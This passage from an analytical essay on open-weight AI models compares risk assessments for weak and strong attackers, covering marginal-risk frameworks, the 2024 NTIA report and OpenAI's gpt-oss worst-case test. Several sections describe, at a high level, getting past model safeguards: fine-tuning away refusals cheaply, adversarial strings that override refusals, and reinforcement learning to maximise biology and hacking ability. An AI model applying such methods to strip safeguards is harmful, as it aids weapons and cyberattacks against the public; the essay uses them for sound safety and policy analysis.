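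He also assumes that each group finds its substitute independently. At his baseline rates, there is about a 30 per cent chance that sophisticated adversaries will have a substitute after a year and defenders won't. That chance would be smaller if the usual substitute were a rival open model, because defenders could download it on the same day as adversaries. His figures may therefore exaggerate how far withholding puts defenders behind.

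### Which inputs could be measured

The time from early access to an installed fix is probably the easiest input to measure, if developers and software maintainers keep consistent records, which they don't always do now. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws after five months and found many discrepancies, and the list still covered only a small fraction of the findings. Developers could also give the same real incidents to closed and self-hosted models and count how often each refuses legitimate defensive work.

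Researchers could test how well safeguards deter weak actors by giving novices a harmless stand-in for a prohibited task, with safeguards on for half of them and off for the rest. The difference in how many finish would indicate how many weak actors the safeguards stop, though volunteers may give up sooner than someone with a grudge. Testers already measure how long rival open models take to catch up in hacking, and could do the same for other dangerous skills.

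Strong actors' private routes are much harder to measure, because a group that has stolen or secretly built a model has good reason to hide it. Developers can count the thefts and distillation attempts they detect, but this gives only a minimum. It is also hard to isolate the harm from opportunists who gained the capability through an open release. Police could compare crime before and after the release, but they would need to know which model each offender used and whether the offender would have committed the crime without it.

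## How academic and company assessments chose their attackers

Commey calculates the effect of a release separately for weak and strong actors, but most published assessments of open models don't. Some assume the attacker is a novice, others assume a skilled team, and several never describe the attacker. Two assessments can therefore reach opposite conclusions even when their findings about the model are consistent.

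In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues proposed a common procedure, partly to clear up such disagreements. About half of the 25 authors worked at universities, and a few worked at organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

### Six steps for assessing a threat

The procedure deals with one kind of misuse at a time and has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including how someone would carry it out, who that person is and what resources they have.
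2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk that open models add to this starting point.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk with new or better defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Suppose a fraudster uses an open model to write scam emails. Such emails are already common, and filters catch many of them whether a person or a model wrote them. The model therefore adds risk only if its emails get past the filters more often or deceive more of their readers, or if it lets fraudsters send many more.

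Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to score seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse. The table shows how many of the six steps each study covered clearly, covered partly or left out.

| Kind of misuse | Attacker the study described | Clear | Partial | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised scam emails | People with little skill | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cyberattacks | None clearly identified | 0 | 3 | 3 |
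| Disinformation | Propagandists | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Biological weapons | Individuals without training | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Voice-cloning scams | People with or without machine-learning skills | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Sexual images made without consent | People who need no machine-learning skills | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| AI-made child sexual abuse images | Hobbyist groups and forums | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Only the study of child abuse images covered every step clearly. It set a baseline, finding that realistic computer-generated images made up less than 1 per cent of the material on the forums it examined. It also traced most of the computer-generated images to Stable Diffusion, an open model. Four of the other studies offered no evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong, but on its own it can't show that open models have made a harm worse.

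"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" argues that research on open models has been contentious because studies covered different steps of risk assessment and made different assumptions. In biology, one researcher may find that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses and conclude that it is a threat. Another may find the same information on the internet and conclude that the model adds little. Both observations can be correct, but the researchers disagree about what to compare the model with.

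This explanation is plausible, but the scores are limited evidence for it. The seven studies each covered a different harm, so they don't directly contradict one another, and one study per harm is a small sample of the research. Completing every step wouldn't end all the disagreements either, because two people could do so for the same threat and still reach different results if they chose different attackers.

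### Where the attacker comes in

Kapoor and colleagues say that the first of an assessor's six steps should be to name the likely attackers and their resources, since a lone hacker works differently from a state-backed group. But they don't say which attacker to choose, or tell the assessor to repeat the other five steps for each one.

In one of their two worked examples, sexual images made without consent, Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk with no easy defence. The attackers are individuals or online groups who target public figures or people they know. Many image models can run on a laptop or even a phone, so these attackers all have much the same access, and one conclusion about the risk fits them reasonably well.

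The other example is the automated search for software flaws. They list individual hackers, small groups and state-sponsored attackers, and note that sophisticated attackers already use automated tools. Yet they draw a single conclusion for all three, that the marginal risk was low.

The answer is more complicated when we go through the steps separately for two kinds of attacker. Suppose someone uses an open model to find a flaw in a clinic's software and steal its patient records. The attackers and judgements in this table are hypothetical.

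| Step | Novice working alone | Team of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Can't program; has a home computer and a few weeks | Five experienced hackers with rented computers and a year |
| Existing risk | Low, because a novice struggles to use free flaw-finding tools | High, because the team already uses such tools |
| Existing defences | Routine updates and several layers of security stop nearly every attempt | The same defences slow the team down but sometimes fail |
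| Marginal risk | Almost none if the model only points out flaws; large if it can carry out the whole attack | Some time saved; more if the model finds flaws that the team's own tools miss |
| Ease of defence | Prompt updates remove many easy targets | The clinic's software supplier has to find and fix the flaw first |
| Main uncertainty | Whether the model can finish an attack without expert help | What tools the team already has |

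If the model can only point out flaws, an assessor who chose the novice would report almost no added risk, while one who chose the team would report a modest uplift. If the model can carry out the whole attack, it gives the novice a decisive uplift but may still give the team only a modest one. To estimate the total risk, an assessor would also need to know how many attackers of each kind there are and how much damage they do, which none of the six steps explicitly requires.

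The finding that software flaws posed a low marginal risk is also out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to automate the search for flaws. Open models have since come within months of the best closed models at hacking, so an assessor would have to repeat the analysis for both kinds of attacker.

Even a complete assessment wouldn't settle whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't weigh the risks of openness against its benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

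### Two warnings about future models

The studies of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the first table both appeared in 2023 and warned against publishing the weights of some future models, but their authors had different attackers in mind.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues reviewed the risks and benefits of publishing models that perform a broad range of mental tasks at or above human level. They wrote about "malicious actors" in general, and their examples include non-experts who get help with a known biological weapon and attackers who gain unprecedented hacking abilities.

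They were more specific about who could alter a model. Anyone could switch off Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting one line of code. Fine-tuning takes roughly the knowledge from a graduate course in machine learning, and adding a new dangerous ability is harder because the attacker needs suitable data and enough computing power. They also described researchers who used open models to find strings of characters that override a model's refusals. Finding such a string takes skill, but anyone can paste it into a chatbot, and the same strings worked on closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude.

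Seger and colleagues concluded that some highly capable models would be too risky to publish, but thought they might become safe once society had better defences. They recommended alternatives such as releasing a model in stages or giving access to selected researchers and auditors.

Kapoor and colleagues objected that this study gave no evidence that open models had contributed to cyberattacks, and didn't compare them with closed models or the internet. That is a fair description of the evidence, but Seger and colleagues were mainly concerned with future models. They wrote that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the level needed for the most extreme harms, so a lack of incidents that year is only weak evidence against their warning.

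Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, considered a more specific attacker, someone without the laboratory skills to assemble an influenza virus. They cited an estimate that up to 30,000 researchers have those skills, and worried that a model could help people who lack them obtain the virus in other ways.

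To test this, researchers held an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 17 participants, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each participant posed as a terrorist who wanted the 1918 influenza virus and was supposed to state this purpose openly. The researchers chose a virus that is unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today, because most people have some immunity to its descendants.

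The participants questioned Meta's Llama 2, the largest open model at the time, and a copy that developers had fine-tuned to stop refusing. Meta's version almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the copy almost always tried to help. Nobody gathered all the necessary information in the one to three hours available, but one participant came very close. The fine-tuning had cost about $200, compared with several million dollars to train the original model.

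Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would give more people the ability to obtain pandemic viruses, however well the developer had trained those models to refuse. They proposed that developers who publish weights, or fail to keep them secure, should be liable for any resulting catastrophe and have to insure against it.

The experiment supports the claim that refusals offer little protection once the weights are public. It is much weaker evidence about how much a model helps an untrained attacker, because it lacked the search-engine-only comparison group used in later biology trials, and some participants had training in biology. Several learned that obtaining the virus would be feasible for someone with suitable laboratory skills, which an untrained attacker doesn't have. The organisers found that the modified model could guide a user along the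 easiest route in half an hour, provided the user could recognise its mistakes. The 2023 Llama 2 model may therefore have been more useful to someone with expertise than to the attacker Gopal and colleagues were worried about.

They anticipated the objection that all this information was already on the internet. They replied that a model makes information easier to find and understand, and that people are more likely to try something that looks easy. If so, open models could increase both the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeds, but the experiment didn't measure either effect.

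The two studies considered different attackers, so the same evidence would affect them differently. Proof that untrained people can't do the laboratory work even with a very good model would remove most of the support for Gopal and colleagues' conclusion, but it would leave Seger and colleagues' concern about cyberattacks. Proof that capable groups can easily get similar models elsewhere would weaken part of Seger and colleagues' case and hardly affect the other study.

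### When each release becomes the next baseline

NTIA and several developers also rely on marginal risk, so a flaw in the concept could affect many decisions. The main criticism is that each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

Suppose developers may publish a model if it raises attackers' chance of success by no more than one percentage point above what the best existing open model allows. If the chance starts at 1 per cent, ten releases could raise it to 11 per cent without any developer breaking the rule. Limiting the total rise to four points above the original 1 per cent would block the fifth of these releases.

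The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly getting hotter. Developers also use different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes companies that compare their models with competitors' models, without a common reference point. If each company's model becomes part of the next company's baseline, the total risk can rise without anyone noticing.

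Open weights make the problem worse because an open model that turns out to be dangerous stays in the baseline, whereas a company can shut down a closed one and lower the baseline again. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to make an open release depend on a comparison with the previous one.

Defenders of the marginal-risk approach reply that withholding a model can prevent only the harm it would add. In the example, withholding the tenth model would keep the chance of success at 10 per cent instead of 11. A developer that judged the model by the whole 11 per cent would be counting existing risk against it, and might give up large benefits to prevent a small part of the harm. The first *International AI Safety Report* likewise says that considering marginal risk helps keep precautions in proportion to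 the danger.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the related argument that, for harms that already exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, it is usually better to set limits on the increase that AI causes than on the total. The increase should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

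This reply convincingly explains what one developer can prevent, but it doesn't solve the problem for developers as a group, because each of the ten could correctly say that its own model added only one point. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recognises a further danger, which is that if companies also count the models they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

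A developer can use both measures, because marginal risk indicates how much one release would change the risk, while a comparison with a fixed starting point shows how far total risk has moved. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the combined effect of past releases should change the threshold for the next one. The fixed comparison would be most useful for tracking weak actors, because nearly everything they can do with AI comes from models that others have made available. A state that builds its own models would keep gaining ability even if everyone else stopped releasing theirs.

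### How developers describe attackers

Many developers have published policies that typically commit them to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a threshold of dangerous capability, such as being able to help a certain kind of person make a biological weapon. When the safeguards begin depends partly on how the policy describes that person, because a model may be able to help an expert long before it can help a beginner, or the other way round.

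Twelve developers had published policies by April 2026, and Zhang collected every description of an attacker in them. Several describe novices. For chemical and biological weapons, Amazon refers to "a non-subject matter expert", and the Emirati company G42 refers to someone with only introductory biology experience. OpenAI uses the word "novice" but defines it as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which would exclude most of the public.

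Other policies include expert attackers. Microsoft considers both people with a general scientific education and experts with a doctorate in a related field. Meta describes attackers ranging from small cells with low or moderate skills to well-resourced groups of highly skilled people. The AI company Magic gives the most detailed description, of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing to attack critical infrastructure. Neither "novice" nor "expert" describes this attacker well, because he has a student's skills but far more money than most students.

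Zhang found no description of the attacker in the policies of Cohere, NAVER or Nvidia, for either cyberattacks or weapons. Even a policy that mentions attackers may leave important terms undefined, for example by not specifying how much money makes a group "well-resourced".

These omissions make it hard to check whether a company's tests are realistic, because a test can only be realistic for a particular attacker. OpenAI says it tries to approximate the most that attackers could get out of a model, and Meta says it considers what money, computing power and laboratories attackers would have.

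Major developers of open models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not published such descriptions. Zhang points out that these companies have the greatest exposure after a release, since they can't monitor users or withdraw the model. A company might have considered attackers privately, but outsiders can't tell which ones or whether its tests were suitable. Most policies of this kind are still voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues observe of AI risk management in general.

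This isn't true of every company that publishes weights. Meta and OpenAI have both released open models and describe attackers in their policies. Z.ai helped write the 2026 framework that divides the users of open models into four tiers, which is more detail than most of the twelve policies contain. The framework doesn't by itself show which attackers Z.ai used when it tested its own models.

### OpenAI's test with a skilled attacker

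OpenAI gave a much fuller account of its attacker when it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) noted that developers of recent open models had estimated harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are a poor guide to what an attacker could do after removing the refusals, so Wallace and colleagues attacked gpt-oss-120b themselves before its release.

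To test gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The attacker couldn't train a similar model from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. The researchers used the company's own reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for good answers so that it gradually produces more of them.

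They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. Next they trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, using specialist questions, a web browser and laboratory instructions with planted errors for the model to find. They trained another version on 264 challenges from hacking contests and gave it standard security-testing tools.

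The researchers compared the results with those of three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and one closed model, OpenAI's o3. For biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most an attacker might get from it by jailbreaking or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards.

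In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical knowledge and lower on OpenAI's three other tests. It beat the experts' score of 20 per cent on written questions about the stages of making a biological threat, but did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was generally the most capable of the open models, though often by a small margin.

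In hacking, the extra training made little difference. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. The model often failed for reasons not specific to hacking, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level contest challenges. A well-resourced group could make that many attempts while searching published code for flaws, but anyone attacking a live system that many times would risk being noticed.

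OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions that informed the company's decision to publish the weights. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that they couldn't. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

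The rising-baseline criticism applies to the second question, since a series of models could each score only slightly above the last. Wallace and colleagues raise this themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk. The criticism applies less to the first question, because the High level doesn't move when a competitor releases a better model.

Wallace and colleagues gave only gpt-oss the extra training, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from other open models. This would tend to exaggerate how much gpt-oss added. But they may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself, because their training data was limited and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. An intelligence service with better data might get more out of the model.

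### What the test left open about weak actors

For cyberattacks, OpenAI chose a skilled attacker because Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations. OpenAI also used an expert attack for biology, although the High level there depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

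Testing with strong attackers makes sense because if experts with millions of dollars can't get a dangerous ability out of the model, a novice who downloads it almost certainly can't either. Wallace and colleagues say that some of their training data took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have, which helps them estimate the upper limit of what a novice could gain. The same reasoning applies to novices who download a version that someone more skilled has modified.

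An upper limit is most informative when it is low, as it was for hacking. In biology the fine-tuned model did better than experts on some written questions and worse on practical ones. No novices took part, so those scores don't measure how much a novice would gain. A novice might ask the wrong questions or follow a mistaken answer, or might get further than with a search engine.

The comparison with o3 is also less suitable for weak actors. A skilled attacker may be able to bypass a closed model's safeguards, so a version of o3 without refusals reasonably represents what they could already use. A novice who can't do this would get refusals from o3 but full answers from a modified copy of gpt-oss, so the release could help them more than the small difference in scores suggests, unless they already had a modified copy of DeepSeek R1 or another open model.

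The test also did not cover the less-than-catastrophic damage that many weak actors might do. A model can fall well short of High and still help thousands of people commit fraud. To estimate that harm, researchers would need a count of likely users and attempts. They would also need a trial comparing ordinary people who use the modified model with others who use older open models or a search engine.

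## How the 2024 NTIA report treated the two kinds of attacker

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024), the US government's main study of open weights, covers many kinds of misuse, so the attacker it considers changes from chapter to chapter. The discussion of weapons is mostly about non-experts, the chapter on geopolitics is about foreign governments, and much of the chapter on society is about ordinary people who make fake images. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restricting them later. The evidence fell short for different reasons in different chapters, and some of those reasons depended on who the attacker was.

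### The order behind the report

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. He told the Commerce Secretary to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights, report on their risks and benefits, and recommend what the government should do. NTIA, which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, did this work. It asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, held two public events and published its report in July.

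The order's name for a powerful model is a "dual-use foundation model". The full definition is in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). To qualify, a model must:

- have learned from broad data, generally without people labelling it first
- contain at least tens of billions of parameters, which are much the same thing as weights
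- be useful in a wide range of settings
- perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it performs very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

Such tasks include making it substantially easier for "non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also include enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and escaping human control through deception.

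Only the weapons example specifies who the model would help. A model that helped only trained virologists wouldn't fit that example, though it might still meet the definition, because the list is not exhaustive. The cyberattack example could apply equally to a teenager or an intelligence service. So before NTIA began work, the order had already linked weapons with weak actors and left the cyberattacker unspecified.

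The definition also covers models with safeguards against these uses, which makes sense for open weights because users can remove them.

### Three conditions for a marginal risk

NTIA cited Kapoor and colleagues' work on marginal risk and turned the idea into a test. NTIA counted a risk or benefit as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. It is greater for dual-use models with widely available weights than for dual-use models without them.
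2. It is greater for dual-use models than for other technologies, such as search engines, and for AI models outside the order's definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
3. It comes from future open models, over and above those whose weights are already public.

The third condition matters mainly for policies that restrict weights, since a restriction works best on models that nobody has published yet.

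None of the conditions specifies which attacker's alternatives to compare. The same risk can therefore meet the first condition for a novice who can't get around a closed model's refusals but not for an intelligence service that can. In effect, NTIA considered the novice's alternatives when it discussed weapons and the state's when it discussed geopolitics.

The size limit in the second condition is also a problem because, as NTIA acknowledged, the number of parameters is a poor guide to ability. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, was too small to meet the order's definition, but on several tests it beat the older Llama 2 70B, which did meet it. A danger that both models posed equally would not count as marginal.

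### Weapons and non-experts

NTIA gave two reasons why open weights might help non-experts get weapons. More people can use an open model, including people who could not build an advanced model or jailbreak a closed one. Open models are also easy to share, so modified copies and instructions for misusing them can spread without the developer's knowledge. Both reasons apply much more to weak actors than to a state laboratory.

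NTIA thought this danger lay in the future. It wrote that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with these tasks than the internet did. It also pointed out that producing the pathogen or chemical takes expertise and laboratory equipment. Later models might be more dangerous, particularly if developers trained them on confidential or carefully selected data about weapons, or if the models became much better at multi-step reasoning.

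The statement about the internet was firmer than the rest of the chapter. Elsewhere, citing a RAND study, NTIA said that the comparison between open models, closed models and search engines "remains unclear". An endnote to the statement gives AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample. AlphaFold mainly helps people with scientific training, so NTIA's one exception concerned experts, whom this part of the report mostly leaves out.

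The report does consider experts when it discusses biological design tools, AI models that help scientists design proteins, DNA sequences and the like. Chatbots mostly pass on existing information, whereas a design tool may create new information. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA about Evo, an open model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins. Less than a month after its release, somebody had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The centre argued that a developer who leaves a dangerous ability out of an open model can't be sure that nobody will add it later.

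That kind of fine-tuning takes specialist data and knowledge, so Evo is better evidence about skilled users than about novices. Evo also had only about 7 billion parameters, too few to meet the order's definition. NTIA argued that capable design tools of any size belonged in the discussion, but its main account of weapons risk was still about non-experts.

### Cyberattackers of every skill level

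NTIA described both kinds of attacker in its discussion of cyberattacks. It thought fine-tuning an open model for hacking would be especially useful to groups that attack often enough to have plenty of training data and somewhere to experiment, two things few amateurs have. But it also warned that open models might increase the number of attacks until law enforcement could no longer respond effectively, which is the worry about many weak actors.

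In an endnote, the NTIA report quoted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which expected any near-term gain in finding and exploiting software flaws to be limited and to go to attackers who were already capable. The centre thought it realistic that shortages of expertise, equipment, time and money would matter less as better models spread. NTIA thought the near-term gain from open weights might be larger for phishing and similar deception than for other attacks.

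NTIA also gave reasons to doubt that open models would change much. Attackers with few resources had been getting better tools for years, some of them free, so AI might only continue the trend. Hackers whose methods already worked might not bother to adapt a model, and defenders could use the same models.

NTIA concluded that the marginal risk was unclear and probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's existing ability. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024. But NTIA didn't judge the risk for any particular attacker, so a reader can't tell whether the risk was small for everyone or large for some and negligible for others.

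### Foreign governments

The chapter on geopolitics covers "countries of concern", the US government's term for rival states such as China. NTIA worried that such a country could take an American open model instead of paying to train its own, and spend the savings on something else. Its engineers could learn from the model's design, as leading Chinese laboratories had already learned from Meta's Llama. Its armed forces could run the model on their own computers, where the American developer couldn't see how they used it. Free models might also weaken US controls on chip exports, because a country that downloads a finished model needs fewer advanced chips than one that trains its own.

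NTIA and OpenAI drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. OpenAI reported that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt several state-linked hacking groups that were misusing GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI argued that if the weights of those models had been public, the hackers could have run them on their own hardware and nobody could have cut them off. NTIA inferred that hostile states might use closed models even when open ones were available. If so, publishing weights may add less to what those states can do.

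Both could be right, because OpenAI was writing about detection and NTIA about access. But NTIA's inference is weak. OpenAI can detect only the people who use its own models, so it would have made the same report if those groups had also been using open models every day. The groups may also have chosen GPT-4 because it was better than any open model at the time. That advantage has shrunk, since the best open models are now only months behind, and a group that has lost its account has a new reason to want a model that nobody can take away.

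NTIA said it did not know how much open models added to rival countries' military research. Its worry about lost technological advantage was also based on the state of the industry in 2024, when many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries.

### Foreign agents and high school children

NTIA was most certain about the risk from sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. It found that open models had increased this risk beyond what closed models and older technology allowed, because people could make so many images so quickly. A user needs only a set of pictures to fine-tune an open model to make such images, while the provider of a closed model can block the request. NTIA recognised that closed models also contributed to the problem. A closed model produced the fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early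 2024.

The report was less sure about political deepfakes. In January 2024, someone used a proprietary tool to imitate President Biden's voice in a recording that discouraged people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. Since closed models could already do this, NTIA thought the open models covered by the order might not make political deepfakes much worse. It also reported that researchers disagreed about disinformation more widely. Some expected AI to make campaigns cheaper and larger, while others argued that propagandists are limited by the difficulty of getting people to see false stories, not by the cost of producing them.

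NTIA came closest to comparing strong and weak actors directly in a passage about uncertainty. It wrote that deepfakes are a problem when a foreign agent can use them to disrupt an American election, but that the risk is "magnified" when high school children everywhere can make fake videos of their classmates. This is the weak-actor argument, that the danger grows with the number of people who can use the tool. But the two harms are different in kind. A disrupted election could affect a whole country, while fake videos could hurt many children one at a time, and NTIA didn't try to weigh one against the other.

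### Why the finding on sexual images did not lead to restrictions

NTIA found that open models had made the problem of sexual abuse images worse, but it did not recommend restricting them, mainly because the models were too small. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people had used to make such images, has 860 million parameters, and NTIA knew of no open text-to-image model with more than 10 billion. A restriction on dual-use foundation models would not have covered any of these image models, and NTIA used them as an example of a risk that a restriction might fail to address.

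A new rule would also have come too late, because the models people were using for this purpose were already public and could not be recalled. NTIA suggested other measures for such harms, including better moderation on online platforms and support for victims.

NTIA's finding doesn't fit its own test very well. Under the second condition, a risk is not marginal if smaller models pose it equally, and here smaller models were causing the harm. NTIA said it was extrapolating from them to larger models. That may be a sensible forecast, but people who want these images have little need for a larger model if a small one already makes realistic pictures. As a result, the best-documented harm by weak actors had little influence on the recommendation about weights.

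### The template in the appendix

The appendix is more specific about attackers than the rest of the report. It provides a template for deciding when a risk has become serious enough to act on and works through one example. In the example, AI models could allow more people to create a weapon, and with smaller teams, which makes it more likely that a malicious person inside the United States will make and use one. NTIA expressly separated this from the risk that scientifically sophisticated actors will create new and more potent weapons.

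An agency using the template would track how much specialist knowledge a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, from a doctorate down to an average adult's knowledge, and how hard the materials are to get, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. It would then use these two indicators to look up its options in a grid. In the version below, "models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting access to specific materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on fine-tuning closed models with certain kinds of data, such as biological data.

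| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
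| Specialist supplier, lightly regulated | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavily regulated | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

The report lists restricting models as an option in every case where the AI enables average people, hobbyists or people with a relevant bachelor's degree to make the weapon. It is an option in three of the four cases for people with a master's degree, and in none of the cases where only people with doctorates could make the weapon. When the materials are already heavily regulated, restricting models is the only option the report lists for the two least expert groups, presumably because little more can be done to restrict the materials.

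NTIA doesn't explain the pattern, but the difference in the number of people involved would justify much of it. In Righetti's estimates for biological weapons, a hypothetical AI coach would enable about 30,000 more laboratory biologists with doctorates to make a virus, compared with 2 million more people with science degrees. If people in both groups were equally likely to try, a biologist's attack would have to do about 67 times as much harm as a graduate's for the two groups to add equal risk.

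A factor of 67 is large, but it is possible if the biologist can design a more contagious virus and the graduate can only copy a known one. The template leaves out that possibility because it excludes sophisticated scientists who make new weapons, so an agency that relied on this grid alone could decide to do nothing about a model that gave a few experts a decisive uplift. To cover those experts, the agency would need another grid that accounted for how much damage a weapon could do.

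The grid has two other gaps as a test of open weights. Neither indicator measures how many people an attack needs, although the example mentions smaller teams, and neither measures what open weights add beyond closed models. A closed model that could guide an average person through making a weapon would fall in the same cell of the grid, and the government might restrict access to it too.

NTIA used the template to illustrate how a decision might work, and said it was not recommending particular thresholds or remedies. It expected specialists to write the actual thresholds and remedies, and thought agencies already monitoring these dangers should lead in their own fields. The template isn't a statement of US policy, but it is the only place in the report where NTIA set out what kind of evidence could lead to a restriction, and that evidence concerns how little expertise an attacker needs.

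### From mixed evidence to monitoring

NTIA considered three policies: restricting weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring because there was "not sufficient evidence" to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate at the time or that they never would be. The table below shows the evidence it had.

| Harm | Main attacker considered | What NTIA found | Obstacle to restricting weights |
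|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Non-experts | No extra help from current models | The risk had not yet appeared |
| Cyberattacks | Attackers of all skill levels | Unclear, and probably varies with skill | No estimate for any one attacker |
| Military use | Rival states | Size of the added risk unknown | States might use closed models or build their own |
| Sexual images | Ordinary users | Added risk | The models were too small and already public |

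NTIA did not have good evidence in any of these four areas of a present risk that restricting large open models would reduce. However, the phrase "not sufficient evidence" covers different situations. NTIA believed that current models gave novices no added help with weapons, but it had little information either way about rival states. More trials with novices could change the first judgement but not the second, which depends on finding out what foreign governments do in private.

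The outcome also depended on where NTIA placed the burden of proof. It held that restrictions would heavily burden users of open models and should require significant evidence of risk. Since the evidence was uncertain, developers remained free to publish. Someone who put the burden of proof on developers could have read the same chapters and recommended a pause, because nobody can recall published weights. NTIA answered that a ban would also stop researchers from learning more about the models. It added that a ban might drive talent and investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing.

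Some of those most concerned about biological risks wanted something close to what NTIA proposed. The Johns Hopkins centre called the risks from biologically capable open models grave, but it wanted the government to prepare export controls in case they were needed rather than impose them immediately.

Under NTIA's plan, the government would first collect evidence through audits, research and a list of risks with warning signs for each. It would then compare the warning signs with thresholds set in advance. If a risk crossed its threshold, the government could restrict access to models or take other measures, such as limiting the sale of dangerous materials. NTIA admitted that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

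A central part of the plan was to measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. In their comments, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put it at about a year and a half, while the company Unlearn.AI suggested six months to a year. Open models are now only months behind, so a government that waits for a closed model to cross a threshold before drafting rules could easily run out of time.

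### What a report about one kind of attacker would have concluded

If NTIA had considered only weak actors, it would still have lacked a strong case for restricting large language models in 2024, because it believed those models gave novices no extra help with weapons. But sexual images would have been its main finding instead of an exception. It would probably have asked for the power to deal with small image models, perhaps by requiring developers to filter their training data or hosting sites to remove models made for abuse. For weapons, it could have adopted something like the grid as its policy, using trials with novices to show when a model had crossed the line.

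That grid includes no restrictions on models that benefit only people with doctorates, so it would have been no use in a report confined to strong actors. Such a report would have covered biological design tools, experienced hackers and rival armies in more depth. The case for restricting exports of American weights would have looked stronger, since the United States then had many of the best open models and other countries had fewer substitutes. Even so, the report might well not have recommended restrictions. RAND advised NTIA to consider which foreign actors could build equally capable models themselves, and a state that can do so loses little when an American company withholds its weights.

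Later events would also have affected the two reports differently. Chinese developers took the lead in open models, which would have removed much of the purpose of a policy aimed at rival states. A policy aimed at novices would have become more urgent as models improved, as Anthropic's warning about Claude Opus 4 suggests, but the Chinese models would now make it less effective too.

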